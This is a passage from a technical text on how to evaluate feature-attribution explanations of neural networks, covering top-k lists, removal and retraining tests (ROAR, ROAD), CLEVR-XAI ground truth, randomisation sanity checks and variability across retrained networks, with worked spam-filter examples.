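An analyst usually sees only part of the list of relevances. The simplest rule is to show the k features with the largest absolute values. Warnecke and colleagues use the top ten as a typical case and the top 50 for DAMD. This fixes how much the analyst has to read, but the cutoff may separate features that belong together. For the example email, the top three features from integrated gradients include only one of the two trigger words, although both have a relevance of 1/2.

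A top-k list also has to be repeatable. Warnecke and colleagues got the same list in every run with plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP. On average, the lists from LIME, SHAP and LEMNA shared less than half of their features between runs, because these methods alter the input at random. On DAMD, the overlap was 4% or less.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that even a short list of features is hard to use if they all have similar relevance. It therefore also measures the entropy of top-k lists.

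Another rule is to show all features above a threshold, such as the 0.2 in the GoldDream example. The length of the list adapts to the input, but comparisons between methods depend on the threshold. One measure in *DocXEval* is the share of feature groups above a threshold. A third rule adds features in order of absolute relevance until they cover a chosen share of the total. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) uses a share of 80% to count how many concepts, or patterns learned by the network, a person would have to study. The table gives the number of features that remain for the example email.

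| Rule | Plain gradient | LRP, ε near zero | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.2 of the largest absolute relevance | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| More than 0.4 of the largest absolute relevance | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 80% of the total absolute relevance | 3 | 3 | 4 |

LRP has a shorter list than the plain gradient with a threshold of 0.2 but a longer one with a threshold of 0.4.

The share should be computed from absolute relevances, or separately for positive and negative ones. For integrated gradients, the signed relevances add up to only 1, because the known sender's −1 cancels part of the evidence for spam. The link and one trigger word would account for 117% of that sum.

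*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) uses the network's output to decide where to cut the ranked list of features. Its effective complexity is the smallest number of top-ranked features that a user must keep for the expected error to stay within a chosen tolerance. Computing it takes extra passes through the network, and the opposite effects of removed features can cancel. If we keep only LRP's link and attachment in the example email and set everything else to zero, the score is still 1, because losing the trigger words lowers it by one point and losing the known sender raises it by the same amount. Adding the known sender back to the list lowers the score to 0.

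A top-k list is the most practical choice for an analyst with limited time, provided it includes the share of total absolute relevance that the k features cover. In the earlier example with 1,000 features and a MAZ area of 0.99, the top ten features cover only 10%.

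## Testing whether the highlighted features matter to the prediction

A short list of features helps an analyst only if the classifier uses them. The most direct check is to remove the features that rank highest and see how far the score falls. If it hardly changes, the list probably names the wrong features.

### The removal test

Warnecke and colleagues call the result of this test the descriptive accuracy. They set the k most relevant features of an input x to zero and run the classifier again:

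DA_k = f_c(x with its k most relevant features set to 0)

Here f_c is the output for the class that the classifier originally chose. They repeat this for larger and larger k, average over many inputs and calculate the area under the curve. A smaller area is better, despite the name, because it means the score fell early.

Anyone who runs such a test has to make three choices:

- **Replacement.** Zero works for yes/no properties. For the Android classifier DAMD, Warnecke and colleagues replaced instructions with one that does nothing, and for VulDeePecker they replaced tokens with an embedding of zeros. For pictures, the replacement may be black, an average colour or a blurred copy.
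- **Number.** The test can stop after a few features or continue until none are left.
- **Order.** The most relevant features can go first, in which case the score should fall quickly, or the least relevant ones, in which case it should stay high.

The table shows the spam score of the example email as its five properties are removed one by one. Integrated gradients rank them in the order link, first trigger word, second trigger word, attachment, known sender. The plain gradient and LRP with a very small ε share a different order, which puts the attachment second, ahead of both trigger words.

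| Properties removed | Integrated gradients, most relevant first | LRP, most relevant first | Integrated gradients, least relevant first | LRP, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features are removed in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant, both methods begin with the link, and removing it lowers the score to 0. LRP ranks the attachment next, but removing it has no effect once the link is gone. Integrated gradients rank the two trigger words next, and the score falls to −1 at the third step, when both are gone. No other order lowers the score faster than this one. The two methods would tie if the test stopped after two steps.

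LRP does better when the least relevant features are removed first. Both methods rank the known sender as least relevant, and removing it raises the score to 2. Next in the integrated gradients ranking is the attachment, and removing it lowers the score by one point. Next in the LRP ranking is one of the trigger words, and removing it doesn't change the score as long as the other is still there. The two tests use the same explanations and differ only in the order of removal.

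If we removed one feature at a time, both trigger words would appear irrelevant. The sign of the relevance also matters, because if we ranked features by their absolute relevance under integrated gradients, we would remove the known sender first and the score would rise.

### Results on four security classifiers

Warnecke and colleagues ran the test on the same classifiers and methods as in their sparsity measurements. The table gives the areas under the curves, and the last column is the mean of the four areas.

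| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |

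Integrated gradients did best on three classifiers and were 0.003 behind LIME on VulDeePecker. LRP was close behind integrated gradients except on VulDeePecker. On Mimicus+, removing the 25 properties ranked highest by each of the three white-box methods, out of 135, brought the score to its lowest level.

The plain gradient matched LRP on Drebin+ and Mimicus+ but did far worse on the other two. On DAMD, its explanations were almost as sparse as LRP's, but removing the instructions it ranked highest left most of the score intact, so an analyst would have received a short list of the wrong instructions.

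The type of feature may explain the difference. For yes/no properties that a file has, the plain gradient equals gradient × input, which estimates the effect of removing a feature. The two are not equal for the embeddings in DAMD and VulDeePecker, so the plain gradient doesn't estimate that effect there.

A removal test can also settle cases where intuition misleads. In one code snippet, a call to memmove copies 100 characters into space for 50. LIME highlighted this call. Integrated gradients highlighted an earlier call to wmemset, which only fills the source with characters and which LIME scored as evidence against a flaw. An explanation is supposed to show what the network relied on, which may not be the bug, but a programmer would prefer LIME's explanation because the bug is in the memmove call.

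### Inputs unlike the training data

A picture with thousands of blanked-out pixels is unlike anything the network was trained on, so the score may fall because important pixels are missing or just because the picture is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, an image network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained the network from scratch on pictures altered in this way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall was therefore due to the unfamiliarity of the pictures, not missing information.

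Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly when they did not retrain the model, which made this ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), applies this to attribution methods. It ranks the pixels of every training and test picture, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains a new network. The test takes a lot of computation, since they repeated each training run five times and their full study required 540 altered datasets. The table gives the new networks' accuracy, in per cent, with 90% of the pixels replaced. A lower accuracy means a better ranking. Birdsnap contains pictures of birds and Food 101 pictures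 of dishes.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Edge filter that ignores the network | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, plain gradient | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |

Plain gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random rankings. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients for noisy copies of the input before averaging them, did far better. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP.

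A second experiment, which kept the top-ranked pixels and replaced the rest, suggests one cause of the poor results. On Birdsnap, networks trained on only the 10% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest reached 62.64% accuracy, against 37.24% for a random 10%, so the top pixels were informative. But networks trained on the lowest-ranked 10%, which are the pixels left in the table above, reached 60.30%. The ranking used signed relevance, so the lowest-ranked pixels had the most negative values, and many of them probably also lay on the bird. When Hooker and colleagues squared the relevances first, both methods did slightly better than random. The poor ROAR results therefore seem to be due more to the use of signs than to the choice of pixels.

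Retraining has its own drawback, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, because it tests a new network while the relevances were computed for the old one. If an operator removed one of two trigger words from every email and retrained the spam filter, the new filter could rely on the other. Accuracy may not fall until every feature with the same information is gone.

### Filling in removed pixels

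Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining. Suppose a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method ranks the object's pixels highest, so the test blanks out the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The retrained network can then tell the class from where the blank area is. Its accuracy stays high, so the test gives a good attribution method a bad score.

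They describe the leak with mutual information, the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the picture after the test has filled them in. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third is the information the mask would add to the filled-in picture. Filling every gap with a colour that occurs nowhere else makes the mask visible in the picture. The mask then adds nothing, so the third term is zero and all the information leaked by the mask's shape contributes to the left side.

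To make the mask hard to see, Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), needs no retraining and saves up to 99% of the computation. It also addresses the problem in the spam example, where the ranking depended on the order of removal. The earlier tests gave contradictory rankings of integrated gradients and two smoothed versions of them, depending on whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first, while ROAD gave the same ranking in both orders.

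Consistent rankings can still be biased. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a workshop in 2026) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry relevance maps. An experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this for ROAR. When pixels were removed in the order ranked by integrated gradients, accuracy stayed at its original level until 70% of them were gone. Smoothing the map from another method, InputIBA, raised its result to the level of the best methods.

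A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can infer a few scattered missing pixels from those around them, but not a whole missing region. Blur can't be the only factor, though, because ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, did worse than the plain gradient in the ROAR experiments on Birdsnap and Food 101.

In physical data, features often depend on each other so strongly that removing one creates an impossible state. Higgs and colleagues suggest altering groups of related variables together, which would also help with the two trigger words.

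### The replacement acts as a baseline

The replacement value also determines what the test compares the input with. A test that replaces features with zero compares the input with zero, as do gradient × input, LRP-0 and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. It therefore favours these methods over plain gradients and over integrated gradients with any other baseline.

When the baseline for the example email has all six properties, integrated gradients give the missing signature a relevance of 3 and every other property 0. If a test sets this top feature to zero, the score doesn't change, because the signature is already absent, and the explanation fails the test. Setting the feature to its baseline value instead adds a signature and lowers the score from 1 to −2, a drop that matches the relevance of 3.

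The security study replaced features with zeros or something equivalent, while a plain gradient measures sensitivity to small changes. This mismatch may explain part of the plain gradient's poor result. The plain gradient is still no better a guide for an analyst who wants to know which instructions made an app look malicious, because the analyst is asking about the effect of those instructions being present.

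### Comparing sums of relevances

A ranking discards the sizes of the relevances. Ancona and colleagues therefore proposed a test that uses them. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

Σ r_i over S = f(x) − f(x with S set to 0)

If n is the total number of features, this condition is completeness with a zero baseline. If n = 1, it requires each relevance to equal the effect of removing that feature alone, which single-feature occlusion satisfies by definition.

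In the trigger-word example, no method can meet the condition for every n. For n = 1, each word needs a relevance of 0, because removing it alone changes nothing, but for n = 2, the two relevances have to add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare satisfy the condition for all n only if the network behaves linearly.

They therefore measure how closely the two sides of the equation correlate over many sets. The table shows this comparison over all possible sets of the example email's five properties.

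| Properties removed together | Occlusion, one at a time | LRP, ε near zero | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

Occlusion is perfect for single properties but gets worse as the sets of properties grow, because it counts the loss of the link and the attachment twice and misses the trigger words. Integrated gradients is the worst method for single properties and the best for all larger sets.

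Ancona and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They tested 1,000 inputs from each dataset. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of n features, for values of n up to about 80% of the features. Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew. They recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for effects that involve many features. On a shallow network for film reviews, all methods did equally well at almost every n because the network was nearly linear.

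At first, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest in a picture of a handwritten zero affected the prediction more than removing those that integrated gradients ranked highest. After about 20 pixels had been removed, the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. The better method depends on whether the user wants to know about single features or groups of features.

Sensitivity-n avoids the arbitrary choice of a removal order, but it still replaces features with zero, so the objections about unfamiliar inputs and baselines also apply. It also ignores scale, because it measures only correlation. LRP's relevances for the example email add up to 2, although removing all five properties lowers the score by only 1, and the test doesn't penalise this difference.

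### Pictures with a known answer

Another approach leaves the input unchanged and uses a task where people know which features the network should need. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-generated pictures of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object fits the description, so the relevance should lie on it. Because the question determines which object matters, a method can't succeed just by highlighting whatever stands out.

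The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones that may involve several. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues used two measures:

- Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies on the target object.
- Rank accuracy takes as many top-ranked pixels as the object has, and gives the share of them that lie on it.

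Both measures require a single positive number per pixel, so the sign of the relevance does not affect them. The table gives the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object | Mass accuracy, large targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
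| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

LRP was best at finding the right object. Integrated gradients put as much relevance as LRP on objects in general, but more of it on the wrong ones. The plain gradient put about a third of its relevance on the empty background. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient scored slightly higher than integrated gradients in mass accuracy, though not in rank accuracy. On complex questions, with the strictest definition of the relevant objects, the mass accuracies were 0.82 for LRP, 0.67 for integrated gradients and 0.45 for the plain gradient.

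The test assumes that the network uses the target object to answer the question. It might also use the object's shadow, which the benchmark counts as background. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. The results hardly changed, which makes the assumption plausible for this network.

A method's settings affect its score more than the ranking suggests. Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and reported the one that scored best on the benchmark. For LRP, this was the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in the hidden layers and the bounded-input rule in the first layer. Using the ε rule in every layer did very poorly, which is consistent with the poor score of gradient × input, since the two give nearly the same results. Warnecke and colleagues got good results with the ε rule on security classifiers,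 so the two studies' good results for LRP come from different rules.

For integrated gradients, the best baseline was the average colour, a grey close to the background. With a black baseline, both accuracies fell to 0.27, below those of the plain gradient. The grey background differs from black everywhere, so it can receive relevance even though it contains no information. A user without known answers to compare against can't tune the methods this way and may get much worse results.

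### Why ROAR and CLEVR-XAI disagree

Integrated gradients did worse than random in ROAR but were among the best methods in CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues suspect that ROAR's altered pictures and retrained networks differ too much from the conditions of the decision that the relevances explain. That objection is reasonable, but the studies also used different versions of the method. Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline, 25 steps and signed relevances, while Arras and colleagues used a grey baseline, at least 300 steps and only positive values.

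The baseline alone may account for part of the reversal. With a black baseline, the two benchmarks agree more than their conclusions suggest, since the plain gradient did better than integrated gradients on all three datasets in ROAR and also in CLEVR-XAI. The order reversed in CLEVR-XAI only when Arras and colleagues switched to a grey baseline.

### A physical system with known equations

Higgs and colleagues used a different kind of known answer in their 2026 study of the Lorenz-63 system. From the true sensitivities, which follow from the system's equations, they built a separate reference for each type of method:

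- for plain gradients, the sensitivities themselves;
- for gradient × input and LRP, the sensitivities multiplied by the values of the variables;
- for integrated gradients and Shapley values, the sensitivities accumulated along a path from a baseline.

The study compared each method with all three references at 500 states. Agreement on the sign was between 0.90 and 1.00 when the reference matched the method, and between 0.65 and 0.76 when it did not. The gap was much larger for the sizes of the scores, whose correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, leaving out one LRP rule, and 0.19 to 0.33 with the others. Each type of method therefore agreed best with its matching reference, and no method won overall. A benchmark with a single correct answer would have ranked the methods by how similar the question each one answers is to the question being tested.

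The exception was LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, the rule that did best in CLEVR-XAI. Even though Higgs and colleagues used it in only one layer and the ε rule in the others, the resulting attributions had a correlation of only 0.68 with gradient × input, compared with 0.95 for the ε and γ rules. The α = 1, β = 0 rule discards negative contributions, which does little harm when finding an object in a picture, but a forecast depends on the balance between opposing influences.

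The plain gradient is exact for the network, so any mismatch between it and the equations comes from an error in the network. With the other methods, the network or the method itself could cause a mismatch, and the comparison can't show which.

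## Checking that an explanation depends on the trained network

Removal tests measure how much the highlighted features matter to a network. A simpler requirement is that the explanation should depend on what the network has learned. If a method gives the same heatmap for a trained network and for one with random weights, the heatmap can't explain the trained network's decision.

### Why a convincing picture proves little

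*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps for an image network with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses no network, but its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. A viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird in a photograph will readily accept an outline of the bird as an explanation. For an X-ray used to estimate a child's age from the bones, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable heatmaps for a trained network and a random one.

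Gradient × input can redraw a picture because each pixel's relevance includes the pixel's own value. For a linear classifier with random weights w, the plain gradient is w, which looks like noise. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give w_i·x_i, which is a noisy copy of the picture. (Adebayo and colleagues give half this value for integrated gradients, but the relevances would then add up to only half of the change in output.)

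The effect is strongest when most of the input is zero, as with white digits on a black background. The same happens with yes/no features. Suppose a spam filter uses 1,000 properties and an email has ten of them. Gradient × input gives zero to the other 990 whatever the weights are, so every network seems to rely on the same ten properties.

Outlines can also come from the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one small filter at every position of a picture, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which neurons around it are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active neurons is the same around every pixel, so the gradients are equal. The pattern changes at an edge, so the gradients can show outlines even if the filter is random.

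### The randomisation check

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that gradually destroys what the network has learned:

1. Compute the relevances for one input and one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers.
3. Recompute the relevances for the same input and class, and measure how similar they are to the original ones.
4. Do the same with the next layer down, keeping the layers above it random, until no trained weights remain.

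On the image network Inception V3, this took 17 steps. Another version of the check randomised a single layer and left the others trained.

They used four measures of similarity:

- the rank correlation of the signed relevances, which is 1 if both explanations put the features in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated;
- the rank correlation of the absolute relevances;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two heatmaps;
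- the correlation between the edge directions in the two heatmaps.

When Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from the three gradient-based methods with random noise, all four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero.

The spam classifier shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose we change the weights of the three hidden neurons in the score from −1, 1 and −1 to 0.5, −1 and 2, and leave the lower layer unchanged. The table gives the relevances for the example email before and after the change.

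| Method | Original weights | New weights | Rank correlation, absolute | Rank correlation, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0, 2, 1, −1, −3) | (0, 0, −2, −1, 2, 6) | 0.95 | −1.00 |
| Gradient × input | (0, 0, 2, 1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −2, −1, 2, 0) | 0.95 | −1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | (1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 1/3, −1, 0) | (−1/4, −1/4, −2/3, −1/3, 2, 0) | 0.82 | −0.82 |

Evidence for spam has become evidence against it. The signed correlation shows this reversal, but the absolute correlation makes the explanations look almost unchanged. We chose the new weights so that every sign would flip. With randomly drawn weights, only some signs would flip, so the signed correlation would average about zero.

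Adebayo and colleagues found a similar contrast on Inception V3. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero for plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. By the other three measures, the heatmaps from gradient × input and integrated gradients remained similar to the originals, and the shape of the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient passes the check and guided backpropagation fails it. Whether gradient × input and integrated gradients pass depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the heatmap values.

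"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. Its plain gradients differed substantially from those of a properly trained network. With gradient × input and integrated gradients, the signs changed but the shape of the digit in the picture was still visible, so an analyst could mistake the heatmap for an explanation of a working classifier.

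*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) offers further support for integrated gradients. It reports that their rank correlation on an Inception network dropped to nearly zero once the last layer was randomized, and stayed there. Users who plot only absolute values therefore discard the signs, which are the part of the explanation that depends most clearly on the trained weights.

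### LRP rules that lose the later layers

In ReLU networks, LRP with a very small ε gives nearly the same relevances as gradient × input, so the same results apply to it. Rules that count only positive contributions have a more serious problem. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) used the z⁺ rule (α = 1, β = 0) on the image network VGG-16 to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same picture. After scaling, the two heatmaps were practically identical.

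The cause is how LRP passes relevance down. In each layer, it uses a matrix in which each column lists the shares of one upper neuron's relevance that go to each lower neuron. Passing relevance through several layers amounts to multiplying their matrices, so each column of the product is a mixture of the columns of the lowest matrix. With the z⁺ rule, no share is negative, so the mixtures lie between the original columns and become more alike with every layer.

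For example, suppose each layer has two neurons. Neuron A passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, and neuron B passes 40% and 60%. The table shows the share of the relevance in the first neuron when it all starts in A and when it all starts in B.

| Layers passed | Start in A | Start in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 |
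| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 |

After five layers, the starting relevances hardly affect the result. The class and the later layers influence the heatmap only through those starting relevances, so they hardly affect it either. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix gives the same relevances for every starting point, apart from a common factor that scaling the heatmap removes.

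Negative shares can prevent this. If A passed on 2 and −1, and B passed on −1 and 2, the difference between the two starting points would triple with every layer. But large shares of opposite sign also add noise. Sixt and colleagues found that when α and β are large enough, the αβ rule stops converging but its heatmaps become rather noisy.

To measure the convergence, they passed two sets of random relevances down from an upper layer and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if the two have the same proportions. They did this for 1,000 paths on 200 pictures. With the z⁺ rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a network with only six layers.

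| Method or rule | Convergence towards one explanation |
|---|---|
| z⁺, w² and bounded-input rules | Yes, by the matrix argument |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes, in tests |
| αβ rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Considerable on ResNet-50, weaker on VGG-16 |
| LRP-0 in fully connected layers, αβ rule in convolutional layers | Starts in the convolutional layers |
| LRP-0 | No |
| Plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients | No |
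| DeepLIFT | No |

DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this feature, DeepLIFT converged too. They did not include the γ rule in their comparison, but a large γ brings it close to the z⁺ rule, so it may have the same weakness.

Combining rules, as LRP-Composite does, helps only partly. On VGG-16, the fully connected layers could then change how much relevance each area of the picture received, but not which details stood out within an area. The combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50.

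The z⁺ rule nevertheless did best at finding the right object in CLEVR-XAI. The two results are compatible because the shares depend on the neurons' values, which change when the question changes. Sixt and colleagues point out that the standard image collections show only one class per picture, so a method's failure to tell classes apart may go unnoticed. A user can expose this failure by explaining two classes for the same input.

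### Objections to the check

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation check is a poor way to rank methods. They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP scored badly on the check but clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients in a test that blurred the top-ranked regions of 1,000 photographs.

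One reason is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two matching patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is small. A method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which improves their score even if the noise has nothing to do with the decision.

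The other reason is that a network with random upper layers keeps much of its structure. Binder and colleagues give several examples:

- **Ignored features.** If the trained lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no layer above them can use it. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above layer 12, a lake surface, skin and grass had little relevance both before and after.
- **Skip connections.** These carry values past the random layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should also stay similar.
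- **Large values.** Neurons with large values tend to dominate the next layer whatever its weights are. Take two equally large groups of neurons, with values ten times as large in one as in the other. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the formula in the paper puts the chance that random weights let the weaker group match it at about 3%.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the network's weights do. But they recommend using the check only to establish whether the explanation changes at all, not to decide which of two passing methods is better.

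This reply does not remove the problem with the z⁺ rule, because the comparison of two classes uses the trained network, with no random layers, and the matrix argument does not depend on SSIM. A method can also perform well when the test blurs regions and still fail to distinguish classes, since it may identify the regions that the lower layers respond to. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that both the readable pictures and the insensitivity to random weights come from rules that filter out negative values in the backward pass.

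The result of the check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed the check, so this version gave no reason to prefer either.

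### Revised checks

The original procedure is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomises an image transformer layer by layer and compares absolute rank correlations. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduces two versions of the procedure that address the objections.

The smooth version of the test averages the explanations of 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomises the network from the bottom up. With less noise in the explanations, the scores of plain gradients and SmoothGrad became noticeably worse, while those of the z⁺ rule and guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had therefore improved the gradient methods' scores, but most of the gap remained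 after reducing it.

The efficient version compares only the trained network with a completely random one. It sorts the relevances into bins, calculates the entropy H of the number of features in each bin, and measures the relative increase:

score = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

The idea is that a random network has less to explain, so its relevances should be less orderly. But the entropy depends only on how many features fall into each bin, not on which ones. If randomisation changed an explanation from (0, 0, 2, 1, −1, 0) to (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1), the score would be zero even though the ranking had changed completely.

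Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP with the ε and z⁺ rules. All ten passed when the test was scored as yes/no, because every explanation changed to some degree. However, all scored poorly in absolute terms, and none was best across all networks and datasets. The rankings differed strongly between the original and efficient versions of the test. Guided backpropagation, which failed most clearly in the original study, ranked above the plain gradient in the efficient version.

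The z⁺ rule passes the test, but this does not contradict Sixt and colleagues, because randomising the whole network also changes the lower layers, which the rule does depend on.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the checks are. A check would get a perfect score of 1 if its results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under major ones. In each of 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, at least one new version scored higher than the original. But many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the highest score was only 0.74. None of the three checks is reliable enough to rank plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP against each other.

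### Repeatability and retrained networks

For a fixed network, plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP give the same result on every run, unlike sampling-based methods such as LIME. SmoothGrad and expected gradients also involve random draws, so their rankings can vary between runs unless the user fixes the random seed or takes enough samples. Small changes to the input can still alter the explanations from any of the first three methods without changing the prediction.

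An explanation can also change when a developer retrains the network. Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different networks, often with similar accuracy. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) trained several copies of a small image network and explained the same picture with each. For every pixel, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the relevance across the copies, and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

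The coefficient of variation is hard to interpret when relevances can be positive or negative. If a feature has relevances of 1 and 0.8 in two networks, the mean is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the coefficient is 0.11. If the relevances are 1 and −0.8, the mean is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.9 and the coefficient is 9. A mean near zero can make the coefficient very large even if the relevances are tiny.

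On CIFAR-10 and on pictures of facial expressions (FER+), integrated gradients varied more between networks than guided backpropagation did. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro judged this from example heatmaps and gave no overall figure for the variation. They did not test plain gradients or LRP. They conclude that guided backpropagation gives more certain explanations, but the randomisation check suggests that its results may be similar across networks because it hardly responds to their weights.

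They published figures for a removal test that ranked pixels by the mean or the standard deviation across networks. The table shows their results averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A smaller area under the curve is better when the top pixels are deleted first, and a larger area is better when they are added first.

| Method | Pixels ranked by | Area, deleting | Area, adding |
|---|---|---|---|
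| Guided backpropagation | Mean | 0.554 | 0.537 |
| Guided backpropagation | Standard deviation | 0.540 | 0.534 |
| Integrated gradients | Mean | 0.606 | 0.547 |
| Integrated gradients | Standard deviation | 0.571 | 0.542 |

For both methods, the pixels whose relevance varied most across networks affected the class score about as much as the pixels with the highest mean relevance. A high standard deviation is therefore no reason to dismiss a feature. Its relevances may vary more because they are large.

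Two networks may use different features, so a difference between their explanations isn't necessarily an error. An operator who wants to know why the installed filter blocked an email needs only that filter's explanation, but a researcher who wants to know what identifies spam in general should look for features that rank high in several retrained networks.

### A short list of checks

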